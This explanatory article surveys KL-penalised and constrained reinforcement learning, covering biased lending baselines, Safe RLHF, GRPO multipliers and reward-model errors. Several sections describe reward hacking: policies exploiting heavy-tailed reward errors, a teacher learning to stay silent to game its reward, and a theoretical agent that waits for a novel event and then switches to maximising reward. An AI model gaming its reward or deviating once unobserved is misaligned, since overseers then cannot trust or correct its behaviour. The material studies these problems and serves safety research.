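π_new(a_1|s_1)/π_old(a_1|s_1) × π_new(a_2|s_2)/π_old(a_2|s_2) × …

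The method releases the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its reward exceeds a required level, such as the old policy's reward. The weighting used to estimate reward also works for costs and for each group's benefit. But over long episodes, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so evidence is easiest to get for policies close to the old one.

### When the demonstrators were unfair

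That preference for closeness is a problem if the old decisions were discriminatory. Suppose loan officers approved 80% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally qualified applicants from group B. Cloning their decisions copies the gap. Hiding the group label from the learner doesn't reliably help, because other features, such as an address, can reveal the group. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) describes this remedy as "largely ineffective".

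A penalty on distance from the baseline preserves the bias by keeping the ratio between the two groups' odds of approval fixed. The best policy under this penalty starts from the baseline's log-odds of approval and shifts them according to the reward. Equally qualified applicants bring the same expected profit, so both groups get the same shift. The officers' odds were 4 to 1 for group A and 2 to 3 for group B, a ratio of six. If lending is profitable enough to raise the log-odds by 1, the approval rates become 92% and 64%, but the odds still differ by a factor of six. No finite reward shared by both groups, and no positive penalty weight β, changes that ratio. Equal approval rates would require subtracting about 0.9β from the reward for each approval in group A and adding the same amount in group B.

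A hard limit on distance from the officers' policy can rule out fairness. With groups of equal size, the closest policy with equal approval rates approves 62% of each group. Its average divergence from the officers' policy is 0.092 per decision, so no policy within a smaller limit has equal rates.

SPACE could widen its limit, as it does for an unsafe baseline, but only if the measured cost rises or the reward falls. If the bank calculates equality of opportunity from approved applicants alone, the measured cost stays at zero and never causes SPACE to widen the limit. Yang and colleagues didn't test a baseline that treated groups unequally.

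Biased decisions also leave less evidence for correcting them. Wen and colleagues note that there is little data on how reliably a group with few past loans repays, so a learner may wrongly classify its members as risky. The weights in high-confidence policy improvement make this worse. Raising group B's approval rate from 40% to 62% multiplies the weight of each approval by 1.55, so a record of ten straight approvals gets a weight of about 80. If the officers never approved some kind of applicant, no weighting can recover the missing outcomes.

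A Seldonian algorithm may then return "no solution found" and leave the officers' policy in place, although nobody has shown that policy to be fair. With 1,000 held-out applicants from each group, the test would reject the new policy, whose gap is at most 11.4 points, and keep the old one, whose gap is 40 points. When the existing policy is known to be biased, it is better to test whether the new policy's gap is reliably smaller. The same 1,000 applicants per group are enough to show this.

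## How does the trade-off arise in training language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. The baseline is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning begins. The model therefore starts with zero divergence from its baseline, whereas SPACE's agents could start far from theirs. The reference model mostly imitates human writing, because it was trained to predict text that people wrote.

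The reward usually comes from people's preferences, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp[R(B) − R(A)]).

If A's reward is higher by 2, people should prefer it 88% of the time. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, a program can mark the final answer instead. A second model, trained to recognise harm, can supply the cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the combined problem as maximising

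E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ h_C,

where x is the prompt and y the answer. SPACE limits both cost and distance. Here the designer limits harm but charges a fixed price for distance. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which turns the price back into a limit.

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the reference model gives some answer with probability q, a model that always gives that answer has a divergence of ln(1/q). This is about 2.3 nats when q is 1/10 and about 10 nats when q is 1/22,000.

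*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β gains exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between it and the baseline, measured in reward over the baseline. For example, with the unsafe two-action baseline and β = 1, the car's reward rises from 0.80 to 0.92, and the two divergences add up to 0.12.

### Separate scores for help and harm

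In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but more harmful, so a worker who gives a single ranking has to decide how to weigh the two. Workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% of overall preferences.

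The cost model learns from these rankings and from labels that mark an answer as harmful if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories. The labels set the zero point, so a positive cost means a harmful answer. A limit on cost needs a fixed point like this, and rankings alone can't provide one.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues replace this requirement with a limit on the average cost, plus an adjustable margin. As with any limit on an average, some answers can still be harmful, and because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

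A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also read images, the update is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C,

where J_C is the excess over the limit. This keeps λ positive, but the change in λ is roughly proportional to λ², so a multiplier that has become small responds slowly to new harm. The method also adds the KL penalty to both the reward and the cost, so its total weight grows with λ. In SaGui, a similar link prevented the student from leaving an unsafe guide, but the problem disappears when the penalty is small. With the unsafe two-action baseline and a KL weight of 0.1 in each term, a high enough λ could lower p to about 0.02%.

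Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model rated 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons between the two.

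These gains come from the new data as well as the multiplier. A better test of the multiplier compares the first round with training under seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

Alpaca-7B is another example of an unsafe baseline. Reducing its share of harmful answers from 53% to 2.5% requires a divergence of at least 0.64 nats per answer, which is small for a whole answer. But under a divergence limit of 0.1 nats, at least 31% of answers would have remained harmful.

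### Other ways to enforce the limit

Several later methods change one part of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains that HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a Seldonian guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

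Other researchers simplify the training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) learns directly from preference pairs and trains two models instead of three. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the learned multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but changes both updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average over training.

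### How a multiplier can lose its effect

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Comparing answers within a group avoids training a value network, but dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a Lagrange multiplier.

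Suppose four answers to a harmful request have harm probabilities p of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − p − λp, where λ is the multiplier on the harm penalty. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the four, divided by their standard deviation. With λ = 0, the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. With λ = 3, the gaps between the rewards and the standard deviation are both four times as large, so the advantages stay the same. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, observed this in training. The multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm was no lower than without a limit.

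*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. If they were combined first, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group would have five times the influence of a cost with a standard deviation of 0.1, even if their weights were equal. Standardising them separately restores the balance, although the update no longer matches the original objective exactly. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, the method kept to the specified limits better, with equal or better task performance.

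A limit also depends on the scorer being right on average. Han trained a model with 2 billion parameters that reads images and text, using limits of 10% each on harmful help and on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer, a somewhat larger open model, ranked answers well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. If a scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier steers the true rate towards the limit minus b, which here is −6%. A rate can't be negative, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the true refusal rate was about 2%. This pushed the model away from refusing, which undermined the limit on harm.

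Han used about 200 labelled answers per question to correct the scores in the penalties and multiplier updates, and left the raw scores in the reward. The figures below are averages over three runs, all with a KL penalty.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Final multipliers, harm / refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | none |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.1 / 2.4 |
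| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.9 / 0 |
| Limits, corrected scores, no standardising | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.5 / 0 |

The two middle rows use separate standardising. The refusal rates come from only 100 requests, chosen because they look risky but aren't. On 400 harmless requests, the model refused at most 2%, and its score on a general test of image understanding didn't change. The version in the last row moved less than half as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, as the version with 4.8% harm, and its harm rate was 1.3 percentage points higher.

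The limits apply to the training prompts, so harm rates on other prompts can exceed them. In further tests with harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the harm rates on new prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. On an unfamiliar benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, the best method reduced the harm rate from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above its limit of 10%.

### What closeness protects

The usual reason for a KL penalty is that a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested this in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) by using a large reward model as the true reward and training on a smaller, less reliable one. The reference model had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it only slightly, to 16.8.

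Staying close to the reference policy may also preserve older skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some versions learned from example answers and others through GRPO with no KL penalty. When both did equally well on the new task, the GRPO versions lost much less performance on unrelated tests. Forgetting increased with KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

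In the image experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would minimize the divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The size of the divergence therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers correctly in full sentences 30% of the time, correctly in bullet points 10% of the time and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding correctness alone leads to 75% full sentences and 25% bullet points, a divergence of 0.9 nats from the original. Supervised training on correct answers that all use bullet points leads to a divergence of 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards that are simply right or wrong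 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original.

This supports staying close to the baseline, but not necessarily using a penalty to do so, since these learners stayed close without one. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

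### Exploiting reward errors at little distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small divergence doesn't always prevent a model from exploiting a faulty reward. They split the measured reward into true usefulness plus an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, but are no more useful than it.

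Suppose the probability of a reward error above t is 1/t³. One baseline answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, while diverging from the baseline by only 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10^18 answers. A model that gives one of those answers every 100,000 times also gains at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The same gain therefore takes less divergence when the errors are larger. If the probability were e^−t instead, the gain would take about 10 nats however large the errors.

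The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A learner that samples its own answers would need about a billion attempts to find a one-in-a-billion answer. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to have light-tailed rewards. A search for text with an unusually high reward found an example scoring 2.2, where a normal score is 0.3, but the reference model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. Using that text in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence from the reference model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

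Capping the reward removes the problem but can cause other errors. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards gets the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one, so training doesn't teach it to prefer the smaller loss.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true usefulness without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. But independence is doubtful, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in earlier experiments that true quality eventually falls as the divergence grows. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

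### When the reference model is only an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, but developers trust the people whose behaviour that model imitates. Suppose a person never takes an action, but the imitator takes it one time in a thousand because it can't rule out that the person would. A learner that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

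Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that describes the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. The data fit both programs equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, for a one-time penalty of at most about 0.69Δ nats. Δ is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe. This bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data or on how long the agent runs. More data only makes simple new events rarer, and the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly.

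The danger also depends on the learner being capable enough to find a policy with nearly the maximum reward, and on such a policy being harmful. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the full effect, so they tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model.

In one experiment, the learner played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was the reference model and also wrote the student's replies. When the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used most of its divergence at the start, because once a conversation has fallen silent, Mixtral predicts more silence.

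A limit of 10 nats produced a milder version of the same behaviour. When another language model compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. With the same total limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty messages as shorter ones. The average divergence per token can therefore be small even as the behaviour gets worse, so the researchers recommend monitoring the total divergence.

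The experiment shows that a learner can amplify a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose. The theoretical argument also relies on policies with nearly maximum reward being generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrator. If one model assigns probability 0.9 to a driver braking and 0.1 to coasting, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to the imitator. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody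 knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a language model, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how far the learner can surpass people.

### Measuring a different distance

Laidlaw and colleagues propose changing the measure of distance instead. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. With both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the baseline, they prove that

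true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( measured gain − √[(1 − r²) χ²] ).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_B − 1 under the new policy, where μ_π and μ_B are how often the new policy and the baseline visit each state and take each action there. If r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the baseline.

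Chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the learner raises the probability of something the baseline almost never does. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the one-in-a-billion answers to 1% gives a χ² of about 100,000. Using the even rarer answers once in 100,000 times raises χ² to 100 million, so larger errors become harder to exploit. A strict limit on χ² would also have stopped the silent teacher, since making a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain gives a χ² of about 22,000. But it would also stop the learner from adopting a rare but useful behaviour. χ² still measures distance from the imitator, so it doesn't help with a harmful action to which the imitator assigns a fairly high probability.

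Comparing the states that policies visit matters when small changes in actions accumulate. In a simulated diabetes task, the faulty reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the baseline's −72,600. Chi-squared regularisation on visited states and actions raised it to −47,600, not far from the −43,400 achieved by training on the true reward.

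For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two ways of comparing policies are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. The evidence favoring chi-squared over KL is weaker in this setting. Chi-squared reached a true reward of 16.94 and KL reached 16.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect visited states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. The correlation r is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

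### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematics from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because such a model can move far from its starting point during training. It also replaces the learned reward model with a program that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. This reward is bounded, so Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors can't occur. The program can still reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

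DAPO limits how much a single update can change the model. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% in an update, a further increase does not improve the training objective. But DAPO measures this increase against a recent version of the model, so many small updates can still take the model far from the reference model.

DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base model. The researchers' first attempt with GRPO had scored 30%. They report how much several changes raised the score, but not the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that the penalty had limited the model's performance. *UloRL* (2025) also removed it, following DAPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes others that kept a KL penalty, including REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's method.

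The low forgetting in *RL's Razor* suggests that removing the KL penalty need not make a model drift far, at least with short training on a single task. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. Their tests measured knowledge and skills such as coding but not whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't cover refusals either, so a developer who removes the penalty needs to test for harm separately and, if necessary, add a cost limit like those of Han or Girgis and colleagues.
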